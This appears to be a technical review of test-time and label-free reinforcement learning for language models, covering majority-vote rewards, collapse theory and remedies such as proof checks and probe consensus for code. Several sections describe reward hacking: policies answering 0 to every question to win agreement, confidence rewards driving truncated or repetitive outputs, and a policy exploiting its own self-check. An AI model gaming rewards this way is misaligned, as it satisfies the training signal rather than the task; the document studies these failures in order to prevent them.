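Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 and found that, at the start of training, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The answers were scattered, with the most common one receiving 16.6% of the votes on average. Later in training, label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%.

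The 92% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the untrained model got only 12.9% of single attempts right on this benchmark. A verifier that rejected every answer would be right about 87% of the time but provide no training signal. If the training rollouts were also right 12.9% of the time, the reported figures imply that about a third of the rewarded rollouts were wrong.

### Why the first preference tends to win

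Repeated training on a popular wrong answer can make it more popular, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates with an answer whose share of the vote grows from round to round. He and colleagues proved a theorem about this process. They start from a standard training objective, the expected reward minus β times the divergence from a reference policy. If the reward is fixed and the current policy π serves as the reference, the best possible new policy is

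$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With a majority reward, r is 1 for rollouts that give the majority answer and 0 for the rest. The formula therefore multiplies the probability of every majority rollout by $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, its odds change from $p/(1-p)$ to

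$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\, \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the majority answer starts with a probability of 25% and β is 1. Each full update multiplies its odds by about 2.7, so its probability rises to 48%, then 71%, then 87%. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

In practice, one training step covers only part of the distance from p to p*. The theorem says that p still converges to 1 at a geometric rate, under two assumptions:

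- **The majority answer never changes.** This requires enough rollouts per question that chance doesn't swing the vote.
- **Every step makes progress.** The theorem as stated asks only that p rise at every step, but p could do that and still level off below 1. The proof uses a stronger condition, that each step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to p*.

In the limit, the policy always gives the answer that was most common at the start. It can still reach that answer in different ways, and the relative frequencies of these ways don't change.

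He and colleagues tested the theorem on four mathematics problems, training on each one separately with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer to each problem stayed the same throughout training, and its share of the votes rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. The researchers also trained with an entropy reward on 25 problems, again one at a time. The model's preferred answer went from wrong to right on two of these problems and from right to wrong on one. Training did not change whether it was correct on the other 22.

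When a model trains on one problem at a time, its majority answer is more likely to stay the same. In ordinary training, updates from other questions also change the policy and can change a question's majority answer.

### Two reasons for a wrong majority

A majority vote can be wrong because the sample was unlucky or because the policy really does prefer a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues separated these two causes in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026). They define the *population majority* as the answer the policy is most likely to give, which would win the vote with unlimited rollouts. *Population-majority bias* means that this answer is wrong, and *finite-rollout variation* means that the vote in a limited sample may differ from it.

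Let V be the probability that the sampled vote differs from the population majority. For questions with only two possible answers, the probability that the label is wrong is

$$U = \begin{cases} V & \text{if the population majority is correct} \\ 1 - V & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If each rollout is correct with probability ρ and there are m rollouts, then

$$V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

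so V shrinks quickly as m grows, unless ρ is close to one half. If ρ is 0.6, the vote is wrong about 27% of the time with 9 rollouts and 2% with 101. If ρ is 0.4, it is wrong about 73% of the time with 9 rollouts and 98% with 101. More samples fix the first case and make the second worse, because they remove the occasional lucky vote.

The proof covers only two-answer questions, but the voting results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B follow the same pattern with open-ended answers. Increasing the number of samples from eight to 1,024 raised accuracy by about five points, with most of the gain reached by 64 samples. Voting still fails on about half the problems, mostly because the model gives a wrong answer more often than the correct one.

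The majority answer is often wrong on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi cite *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, in which the majority was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions. The size of the majority doesn't reliably identify these cases, because a wrong answer can have as large a majority as a right one.

Wang and colleagues therefore tried to reduce only the damage from sampling variation. Their method trains on pairs of rollouts, one with the chosen answer and one without, and updates the model more cautiously when the majority is small. It matched or beat the best of three other label-free methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, though in two of those 24 every method collapsed.

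### Where majority rewards have helped

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the questions of one benchmark, without the answers, and then tested it on the same questions. The table shows the share of single attempts that were correct before and after training. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9%, 40.2% | 35.6%, 68.1% | 46.7%, 83.4% | 29.1%, 27.7% |
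| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9%, 24.0% | 32.6%, 59.3% | 55.8%, 83.2% | 33.2%, 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9%, 46.7% | 57.8%, 69.1% | 82.3%, 89.3% | 48.1%, 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6%, 10.0% | 23.3%, 32.3% | 48.6%, 63.7% | 30.8%, 34.1% |

The gains in mathematics are large, although some of these models may have seen the benchmark problems before. When rewarded for majority answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B came close to the MATH-500 accuracy it reached when trained with the true answers. Training on one benchmark also improved its scores on the others, so it had done more than memorize the majority answers.

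The trained model was also more accurate than the untrained model's majority vote. On AMC, it got 68.1% of single attempts right, while the vote over 1,024 samples was right on 50.8% of problems. If training had simply taught the model to always give its initial majority answer, its accuracy could not have risen above the vote's.

The reward helps less on questions that are hard for the model. Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. It gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. Its answers to the easiest questions also shrank from about 2,340 tokens to 620. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so some of the improvement may have come from finishing more of them within the limit.

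Other researchers have had mixed results with the same reward. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the reward improved accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations, lowered it in four and led to collapse in three. All four drops were on GPQA or on mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with general-purpose models of 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

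Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models on 1,024 problems and tested them on different ones. The majority reward produced lasting gains in both mathematics and science only for a math-specialized Qwen model. A general Qwen model improved on science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps, and the other models failed. Training with a self-certainty reward collapsed every time.

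The researchers traced the difference to what the models had learned before reinforcement learning. The Llama model often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't support them. When they first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 43,500 worked solutions that included the full reasoning, the majority reward helped. Fine-tuning on the final solutions alone did not have this effect. Further pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the benefit, but only when combined with the reasoning examples.

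Rahman and colleagues also replaced some of the correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer, which is the label majority voting gives when the majority is wrong. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels replaced, while Llama's results began to deteriorate at 50%. This is consistent with Zhu and Kang's finding that such labels do harm, because Zhu and Kang measured harm relative to training on correct labels, and a model can improve with wrong labels but less than it would have with correct ones.

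The number of training problems also affects whether training stays stable. In one study, He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the majority reward kept rising as the answers got worse. Early in training, the majority reward did at least as well as true labels, even on the full set of about 17,000 problems. The researchers suggest that training on a small set changes the policy only locally. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original model as the one trained on 32.

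### How wrong votes can still give useful updates

The theorem treats each question separately, so it can't explain how a model comes to outperform its initial vote. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) proposes an explanation. Each training step adds up the updates from a batch of questions and applies the sum to a single set of parameters. In the paper's measurements, a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that question, so the change depends mostly on the rest of the batch.

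Wrong labels do lasting damage only if their errors push the parameters in a common direction. Suppose each question contributes one unit of useful update in a shared direction, plus a three-unit error in a random direction. The useful updates add up in proportion to the batch size, but the errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with its square root. Increasing the batch from 4 questions to 256 raises the useful update from 4 units to 256, but the error only from about 6 to about 48.

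To test this, Wilson and colleagues calculated the updates that different rewards would produce from the same rollouts, and compared each with the update from true labels. They used the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they conflict. The table gives their estimates for very large batches with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

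| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True labels, with random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True labels, with flips that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True labels, with more flips that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Self-certainty | Not applicable | 0.902 |

Length-dependent flips mark the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct. They apply the same rule to every question, so their errors add up instead of canceling. The self-certainty reward has a milder form of this problem because it favors confident answers on every question. The estimates for the majority vote were within sampling error of 1 on all five models tested.

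In actual training, rewarding the majority answer also corrected some wrong majorities. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, none of which were in its training data. After 20 training steps, its majority answer was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

Wilson and colleagues compared updates only for groups that contained both correct and incorrect rollouts, because true labels produce no update for the others. This excludes groups in which every rollout is wrong, like the example with the two 12s. Such groups are common on hard questions, and the majority reward often does produce an update for them.

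Training with majority rewards produced a worse model than training with true labels, even though the updates were similar. After 20 steps, the vote over 64 samples was right on 77.2% of MATH-500 with majority rewards and 84.5% with true labels, up from 74.7% before training. Doubling the batch size did not clearly close a similar gap at step 10. Over nine steps, the errors from successive updates added up slightly faster than random errors would. Wilson and colleagues expect this to become a bigger problem when training repeats the same questions many times.

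Their explanation therefore fits large, varied batches better than the small test sets in *TTRL*, where training went through the AIME questions 80 times. Canceling errors also don't easily explain an experiment by He and colleagues, who chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and usually had more than 40% of the votes. One or two labels were occasionally correct early in training, and none were after step 100. Accuracy on two other benchmarks still improved.

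The labels can't have taught the model much about which answers were correct. He and colleagues suggest that training made the model more certain of its preferred answers in general, which helps on other problems where those answers are right. The model may also have learned to answer in the expected format, which is how an earlier study they cite explains the early gains from such rewards.

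## Why majority rewards collapse and how outside checks help

Training on majority answers often improves a model at first and then damages it. He and colleagues tracked this decline in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, using their full collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each step used 64 problems with eight rollouts each, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. After the early gains, accuracy on three sets of competition problems and the share of rewards that were correct both fell, while the majority reward kept rising.

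### Tuning changes when it happens

To test whether poor settings were to blame, they varied four settings one at a time. The table shows the results for the majority reward.

| Setting | Values | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of sampling (temperature) | 0.6 to 1.2 | Labels became unstable at low values; 1.2 delayed the decline but lowered the peak |
| Problems per update | 1 to 64 | With 1, training collapsed within 20 steps; 64 was the most stable |
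| Penalty for drifting | None or 0.005 | The penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps |
| Rollouts per problem | 4 to 32 | Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 and within 220 with 16; it lasted a full pass through the data with 8 or fewer |

He et al. attribute the harm from small updates to rewards that go stale because the policy changes many times before it samples and votes again. But with one problem per update, each step contains 64 updates, so 20 steps amount to 1,280. Some of the apparent speed-up may come from the extra updates.

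With the most stable settings combined and longer training, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

### Short answers and repetition

The same researchers compared the majority reward with four rewards for confidence, and found that the models failed in different ways. One of these rewards multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a rollout:

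$$r(x,y) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The score is the product of the token probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003. The policy therefore learned to write answers that were too short to be useful.

Two entropy rewards had the opposite problem and led the policy to repeat itself. Both average entropy over the tokens, so a policy can raise its reward by adding text that is easy to predict. For example, if 100 tokens have an average entropy of 0.5, adding 100 tokens of near-certain repetition lowers the average to about 0.25.

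He and colleagues suggest that averaging the log-probabilities would probably correct the preference for short answers. But one of their two entropy rewards is this average, so the change may just replace short answers with repetitive ones.

The majority and self-certainty rewards led to a slower decline. The majority reward depends only on the final answer, so neither brevity nor repetition raises it directly. But a policy can still raise it by giving the same final answer every time, without solving the problem.

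### The policy that always answered 0

Rahman and colleagues give two examples from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after 846 steps of majority training on science questions. One question is how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water. In its reasoning, the model multiplies 0.2 moles by 342 grams per mole and correctly gets 68.4 grams, but it gives 0 as its final answer.

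The other question is about the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against a resistance of k times its speed. The reasoning correctly reaches τ₀/k, but the final answer is again 0. Each rollout earned the full reward because every other rollout for its question also had 0 as its final answer.

On these two questions, the model still reasoned correctly about the science, but it had learned to ignore the result when writing its final answer. Two examples are too few to show how often its reasoning remained correct.

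The majority reward favors a policy that gives the same answer to every question. A policy that gives the correct answer in 80% of its rollouts gets an average reward of 0.8, while one that always answers 0 gets 1. Once every rollout ends in 0, all the rewards in each group are equal and GRPO makes no further update, so training can't undo the behavior.

The sharpening theorem doesn't explain this outcome, because 0 would be the model's most likely initial answer to very few questions. To explain how one answer spreads to unrelated questions, a theory has to include how training on one question changes the answers to others.

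### How one answer spreads

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes such a theory. In its simplest version there are N questions, each with two possible answers, + and −. The policy answers + to question i with probability $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-z_i})$, where

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only question i, while v affects every question. For example, v could be a general preference for one answer. The constant λ sets the weight of v.

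If three rollouts vote on each question, the average push on a question is

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

which favors whichever answer is already ahead. With a learning rate η, training then changes each question's score at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all questions. The first term makes the policy more certain of its answer to question i. It shrinks as N grows, because each question gets a smaller share of the training. The second term comes from the shared parameter, which every question updates, so it doesn't shrink with N.

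Suppose half the questions lean towards + and half lean equally towards −. Their pushes cancel, so ⟨F⟩ is zero. Now suppose chance tilts the shared parameter slightly towards +. The model becomes more certain on the questions that lean + and less certain on the others. If the leading answers have probabilities below about 79%, F increases with certainty, so the + questions push harder than the − questions and the tilt grows. Above 79%, F decreases with certainty and the tilt fades.

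The outcome is therefore a race. If the policy becomes certain about individual questions quickly enough, they keep their different answers. If it takes too long, the tilt grows until the − questions switch to +. With more questions, each one takes longer to settle, so the tilt has more time to grow. Collapse becomes likely when the number of questions exceeds

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(F^{*}/F_0)}$$

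where $F_0$ is the push at the start of training and $F^{*}$, about 0.096, is its largest possible value. The number 2.6 comes from simulations. If λ is 0.1 and the leading answers start at 62%, $F_0$ is about 0.058 and the formula gives a limit of about 500 questions. The simulations put it at 536.

This would explain why He and colleagues saw collapse with 512 or more problems but not with 128 or fewer. It also fits Wilson and colleagues' explanation of why wrong votes can be harmless. Their explanation requires that errors on different questions have no common direction, and the shared parameter gives them one.

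Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to compare the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. With majority rewards, it collapsed more often when there were more training questions. Ding constrained a second version so that swapping the two sets of digits always flipped its answer. This canceled any general preference for one answer, and the network never collapsed. When Ding added such a preference back, the network collapsed again, and it did so in nearly every run when the preference was strong enough.

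That is good evidence for the mechanism in a small network. The numerical predictions were less successful. The best method for predicting collapse from the network's initial state was right 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. In one setting where the theory predicted almost no risk of collapse, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

The theory also doesn't obviously explain the effect of group size. It predicts that larger groups raise the number of questions needed for collapse, but He and colleagues found that larger groups collapsed sooner. These are different quantities, so the results don't strictly contradict each other.

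### Advantages near full agreement

GRPO's formula adds to the pressure on minority answers. If a share v of the rollouts in a group gives the majority answer, the advantages of majority and minority rollouts are

$$A_{\text{maj}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}}, \qquad A_{\text{min}} = -\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}$$

For a group of eight, this gives:

| Rollouts with the majority answer | Advantage of each | Advantage of each other rollout |
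|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None left |

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that this destroys diversity because the penalty for disagreeing grows without limit as agreement approaches 100%. But in a group of fixed size, the penalty can reach only −2.65 for eight rollouts and −5.57 for 32. The total update also shrinks as agreement rises. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a group split seven to one has about two-thirds the weight of an evenly split group. The main danger is that a lone correct rollout gets a large penalty, and once no correct rollouts are left, no update can bring them back.

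A unanimous group produces no update, which may help explain why training collapses sooner with larger groups. If the policy gives its most common answer 95% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight are unanimous, compared with 19% of groups of 32. Larger groups therefore keep pushing the policy towards full agreement when many smaller ones have stopped.

### Remedies that rely on the model's own outputs

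Some methods try to choose a better label without any outside information. Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, hold two votes:

1. The policy produces 16 rollouts.
2. A temporary copy takes one training step that makes its favored tokens less likely, then produces another 16 rollouts.
3. For each answer, the method calculates the harmonic mean of its shares in the two votes, $2p_0p_1/(p_0+p_1)$, and uses the answer with the highest value as the label.
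4. A rollout earns 1 for matching the label, 0.5 for matching the first vote's winner if that is a different answer, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the answer 12 gets eight votes in the first round but only two in the second, while the answer 7 gets five and then six. The harmonic mean of the two vote shares is 0.20 for 12 and 0.34 for 7, so 7 becomes the label even though 12 won the first vote. This helps if wrong answers depend more on the model's habits than correct ones do. The method requires 16 more rollouts and an extra training step for each question.

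After two passes through about 14,000 mathematics problems, the average scores on eight benchmarks were:

| Training reward | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 27.8 | 46.4 | 50.2 |
| Dual Consensus | 31.4 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
| True answers | 31.5 | 47.8 | 53.5 |

The second vote seems to account for little of the improvement. When Du and colleagues chose the label by the first vote alone but kept the rest of the method, the 8-billion-parameter model's average on five benchmarks fell from 56.3 to 56.0. The full method trains on the second set of rollouts only when agreement has recently been above 50%. When they always trained on both sets, the average fell to 53.4.

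The runs also lasted only about 220 steps, so they can't show whether the method prevents the kind of collapse that took 1,000 steps in He and colleagues' experiments. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method corrects little when both votes favor the same wrong answer.

**Paraphrased questions** provide another kind of second vote. In Co-Reward, a rollout earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to a paraphrase. This requires more rollouts and a model to write the paraphrases. Du and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model for this, so their version had some outside help.

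With Llama-3.2-3B, paraphrasing beat ordinary voting by 2.8 points in tests by Du and colleagues but lost by 0.4 points in tests by Chen and colleagues. Paraphrasing can also change a question's meaning. A policy that answers 0 to everything will give the same answer to any paraphrase, just as a program that ignores its input can satisfy a metamorphic relation.

**CoVo** looks at the reasoning as well as the final answer. It measures how consistently a rollout's intermediate steps point to its own final answer, and how much they waver towards other answers, which it calls volatility. It turns each rollout into a vector, with consistency as the length and volatility as the angle, and rewards an answer according to the average vector of the set S of rollouts that give it:

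$$r = \frac{1}{|S|}\left\lVert \sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{Con}_i\,[\cos \mathrm{Vol}_i,\ \sin \mathrm{Vol}_i] \right\rVert + r_{\mathrm{cur}}$$

The last term is a separate bonus for exploration. The main extra computation is scoring the intermediate steps against the candidate answers. The rollout about sucrose should score poorly on this measure because its steps point to 68.4 but its answer is 0. However, the policy might learn to write steps that point to 0 as well. He and colleagues list CoVo among the rewards that depend on the model's own outputs, but it is not one of the five they trained with.

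Ding added a bonus for giving varied answers to different questions. This stopped the small Transformer from giving the same answer to every question, but its accuracy still fell to chance, and its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task.

### Remedies that add outside checks

Chen and colleagues use the vote only to propose an answer. In their method, JURY-RL, one language model translates the question and the majority answer into a formal statement in Lean. A second checks that the translation is faithful, and a third tries to prove the statement. If the proof succeeds, rollouts with the majority answer receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0.

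If no proof succeeds, JURY-RL withholds the reward from the majority and compares the minority answers with one another. Let α be the majority's share of the group. The fallback rewards are

$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & \text{for the majority answer} \\ \alpha(s_i - \bar s) + c\alpha^2 & \text{for the other answers} \end{cases}$$

where $s_i$ is the share of the other minority rollouts that agree with rollout i, $\bar s$ is the average of these shares, and c is 0.01. The rewards always add up to zero.

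Suppose four of eight rollouts answer 12, three answer 7 and one answers 5, and there is no proof of 12. After GRPO rescales the rewards, each 12 gets an advantage of −0.02, each 7 gets +0.84 and the 5 gets −2.42. The fallback is therefore another vote, among the minority answers, and it will penalize a correct answer that appears only once, like the 5 here. But if seven rollouts answer 12 and one answers 7, the 7 gets +2.65 instead of the −2.65 it would get under the majority reward. In that case the fallback discourages near-unanimous agreement on an answer that the prover can't confirm.

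Checking only one answer per question limits the number of proofs, but each check still takes a lot of compute. It can involve eight attempts at a translation and 16 at a proof, all by 32-billion-parameter models. By comparison, the policies being trained had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and produced only eight rollouts per question.

Chen and colleagues trained on 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged the scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general ability:

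| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Language model as judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Proof, otherwise majority vote | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Proof, otherwise no reward | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof, otherwise the fallback (JURY-RL) | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL comes close to training with the true answers, but the third row is a reason for caution. There, the majority answer earns the reward with or without a proof, so the reward is the same as the ordinary majority vote in the first row. Yet the scores differ by 4.4 points on one model and 7.3 on another. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to rewarding unproved answers, but the ordinary vote rewards them too. The difference must come from chance or some other detail of the runs, and it is larger than JURY-RL's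 advantage over the ordinary vote.

The proof check also makes mistakes. On the training problems, it accepted 88.0% of the correct answers, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. The language-model judge accepted more of the correct answers, 96.1%, but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct. Chen and colleagues attribute the proof check's errors to steps such as translation rather than to Lean's own checking.

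A tool can also change the vote itself. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to rollouts that a verifier confirms using evidence such as the result of running code. Suppose five rollouts answer 12 and three answer 7, and code confirms two of the 7s. If a confirmed rollout counts as four votes, 7 wins by nine to five. This requires a check for each rollout rather than one for each question. It can let a correct minority answer win, but if the tool confirms nothing, the majority answer still wins and gets the reward.

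For some tasks, the policy may be able to check its own answers. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown puzzles, which ask for an arithmetic expression that uses given numbers to reach a target. Such an expression is hard to find but easy to check. The policy wrote an expression, then checked it when prompted, and the result of the check was the reward.

The share of correct rewards fell around step 200, apparently because the policy was exploiting the check. The share later recovered, and true performance kept improving. An instruction-tuned model improved from just above 60% to more than 80%. The base model of the same size learned with only one of the two checking prompts. A short program could check these puzzles exactly, so the experiment is mainly useful as a test of self-checking.

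Finally, trainers could **buy labels for selected questions**. A label is bought once and can then score every later rollout on that question, whereas individual checks must be repeated for each rollout. Labels are most valuable for questions where the majority is wrong but some rollouts are right, because they replace a majority reward that has negative J with a perfect verifier. These questions are hard to identify in advance, since wrong answers can have large majorities. If no rollout is right, there is no correct answer to reward, but the label still stops training from rewarding the wrong one.

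The experiments by Rahman and colleagues suggest how many correct labels might be enough. On science, their general Qwen models tolerated 70% wrong labels but collapsed with a majority reward. One likely reason is that the wrong labels stayed fixed. A policy that answers 0 to everything matches very few fixed labels but always matches a new vote among its own rollouts. This suggests combining the purchased labels with votes taken once before training, at least for models that tolerate wrong labels as well as Qwen does.

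### Is collapse unavoidable?

He et al. call collapse inevitable for rewards that depend on the model's own outputs, but this doesn't follow from their theorem. A policy that settles on its initial answer to each question stops improving on those questions, but it doesn't necessarily get worse. The claim rests on their experiments, most of which used one small base model and thousands of problems.

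Some runs didn't collapse. Training on 32 problems went through the whole set 600 times without collapsing for all three random seeds. On the full collection, more than 80% of rewards stayed correct throughout training for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In the same comparison, a base Qwen model of that size had almost no correct rewards by step 200, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model failed by step 40.

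The evidence on self-certainty is also mixed. Self-certainty could remain stable in experiments by He and colleagues, though with little improvement, but it collapsed in every experiment by Rahman and colleagues. The stable runs might still have failed later. The evidence suggests that collapse is likely when a base model trains for a long time on many unlabeled problems.

Occasional outside checks can prevent collapse or only delay it, depending on what happens to unchecked answers. If agreement still earns a reward between checks, the model still has an incentive to give the same answer to every question. Egashira and colleagues saw this with their most harmful injected error, where using an exact verifier every tenth step slowed the collapse only slightly.

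JURY-RL changes the incentive by checking the majority answer for every question at every step, so an answer of 0 earns the majority reward only if the prover can confirm it. But it can't repair a policy that has already collapsed. If all eight rollouts agree and there is no proof, the fallback gives each a reward of zero, so there is no update. The check therefore has to start while the policy still gives different answers.

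Mistakes in the check could also bring the problem back. If a translated statement is vacuous, the prover can confirm any answer, including 0. A few such mistakes might do little harm, but if the translator makes them regularly on one type of question, the policy could learn to exploit them. In Chen and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose steadily with JURY-RL, while models trained with entropy and self-certainty rewards collapsed. The runs were long enough for some rewards to fail, but a collapse caused by such mistakes might take longer to appear.

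## Rewarding programs that behave alike

A majority vote needs answers that are easy to compare, such as numbers. Two programs can do the same job with almost no code in common, so a vote that counts identical programs would rarely find a majority. In *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ignore variable names and formatting and treat programs as the same answer if their syntax trees have the same shape, but two correct programs with different algorithms still count as different answers. The other option is to run all the programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs. This doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, so a language model or an automatic generator can supply the inputs.

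### Scoring a program by agreement

*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* turns this comparison into a reward. Before training, the model writes ten inputs for each problem, one at a time, with instructions to make each one structurally different from those before it. These inputs, together with the examples in the problem statement, are the *probes*. Each time the problem comes up in training:

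1. The policy writes 16 programs.
2. The method runs every program on every probe. A program that crashes or times out gets no credit for that probe and has no vote on it.
3. For each probe, the method finds the most common output. If several outputs tie, all of them count.
4. A program's score is the share of probes on which it returned a most common output.

This score is the *Probe Consensus Reward*. For program i it is

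$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\{z_{ij} \in M_j\}$$

where K is the number of probes, $z_{ij}$ is the output of program i on probe j, and $M_j$ is the set of most common outputs on that probe. The term in the sum is 1 if the program's output is in the set and 0 if it isn't. Unlike CodeT, the method never asks a model to predict an output, so it avoids invalid tests of that kind.

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for the interval task, four of them with the < bug, and there are four probes:

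| Programs | [1,3], [2,5] | [1,3], [4,5] | [1,3], [3,5] | [1,9], [2,4] | Score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with the < bug | [1,5] | unchanged | unchanged | [1,9] | 1.00 | +0.76 |
| 2 correct | [1,5] | unchanged | [1,5] | [1,9] | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 that returns a single spanning interval | [1,5] | [1,5] | [1,5] | [1,9] | 0.50 | −0.76 |
| 1 that returns an empty list | empty | empty | empty | empty | 0 | −2.27 |

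On the third probe, four programs leave the touching intervals unchanged and three return [1,5], so the most common output is the buggy one. The score correctly ranks the two worst programs last, but it ranks the buggy programs above the correct ones. Without the third probe, the buggy and correct programs would all score 1.

### How often agreement is right

The researchers compared the scores with the results of LiveCodeBench's hidden tests. The table shows the share of programs that failed them:

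| Score | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or lower | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| 0.9 or higher | 50.7% | 54.6% |
| Exactly 1 | 44.2% | 51.9% |

They conclude that a low score is good evidence that a program is wrong, while a high score is poor evidence that it is correct. But much of this difference probably arises because the problems were hard. Before training, about 74% of both models' programs failed. For the smaller model, a score of 0.5 or lower multiplies the odds of failure by about 4, and a perfect score divides them by about 3.6, so the two are almost equally informative. If three-quarters of the programs were correct and the scores changed the odds by the same factors, over 90% of the programs with a perfect score would be correct, while fewer than 60% of those with a low score would be wrong.

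Using more probes improves the scoring, but most of the gain comes from the first ten. With one generated probe per problem, a randomly chosen correct program outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. This rose to 79% with ten probes and 80% with 20. More probes can separate programs that behave differently, but if most programs share a fault, a probe that exposes it counts against the correct ones.

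Probes can also miss a fault. One problem asks for the sum 1 + N + N² + … + Nᴹ, or "inf" if the sum is over a billion. All 16 programs gave the same output on each of the ten generated probes, which included N = 2 with M = 20 and with M = 30. But for N = 2 and M = 29, two of the programs printed the sum, 1,073,741,823, instead of "inf".

### Rewarding high scores and penalizing low ones

Training directly on the score with GRPO made the models slightly more accurate on a single attempt and noticeably worse over many attempts. The measure for many attempts is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs is correct. The researchers trained on LiveCodeBench's problem statements for up to 150 steps, then evaluated the models on the same problems:

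| Training | Qwen3-4B, pass@1 and pass@16 | Qwen3-8B, pass@1 and pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0%, 34.4% | 25.6%, 34.6% |
| GRPO on the score | 27.8%, 30.9% | 26.3%, 29.1% |
| Penalties for scores below 0.5 | 25.7%, 39.4% | 25.9%, 39.4% |
| Penalties for the lower half, with an entropy limit (ERPO) | 36.7%, 46.3% | 35.1%, 50.9% |
| GRPO on trusted public tests | 33.8%, 35.4% | 32.1%, 37.1% |

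The drop in pass@16 is expected when training rewards the majority, because a correct program that is rare for its problem may stop appearing among the 16 samples.

Penalizing only the low-scoring programs had the opposite effect. It makes programs outside the majority less likely without directly rewarding the majority, so the freed probability spreads over everything else the policy might write. This raises pass@16 but also makes the output more random. With the larger model, entropy grew uncontrollably after about 50 steps and the policy collapsed.

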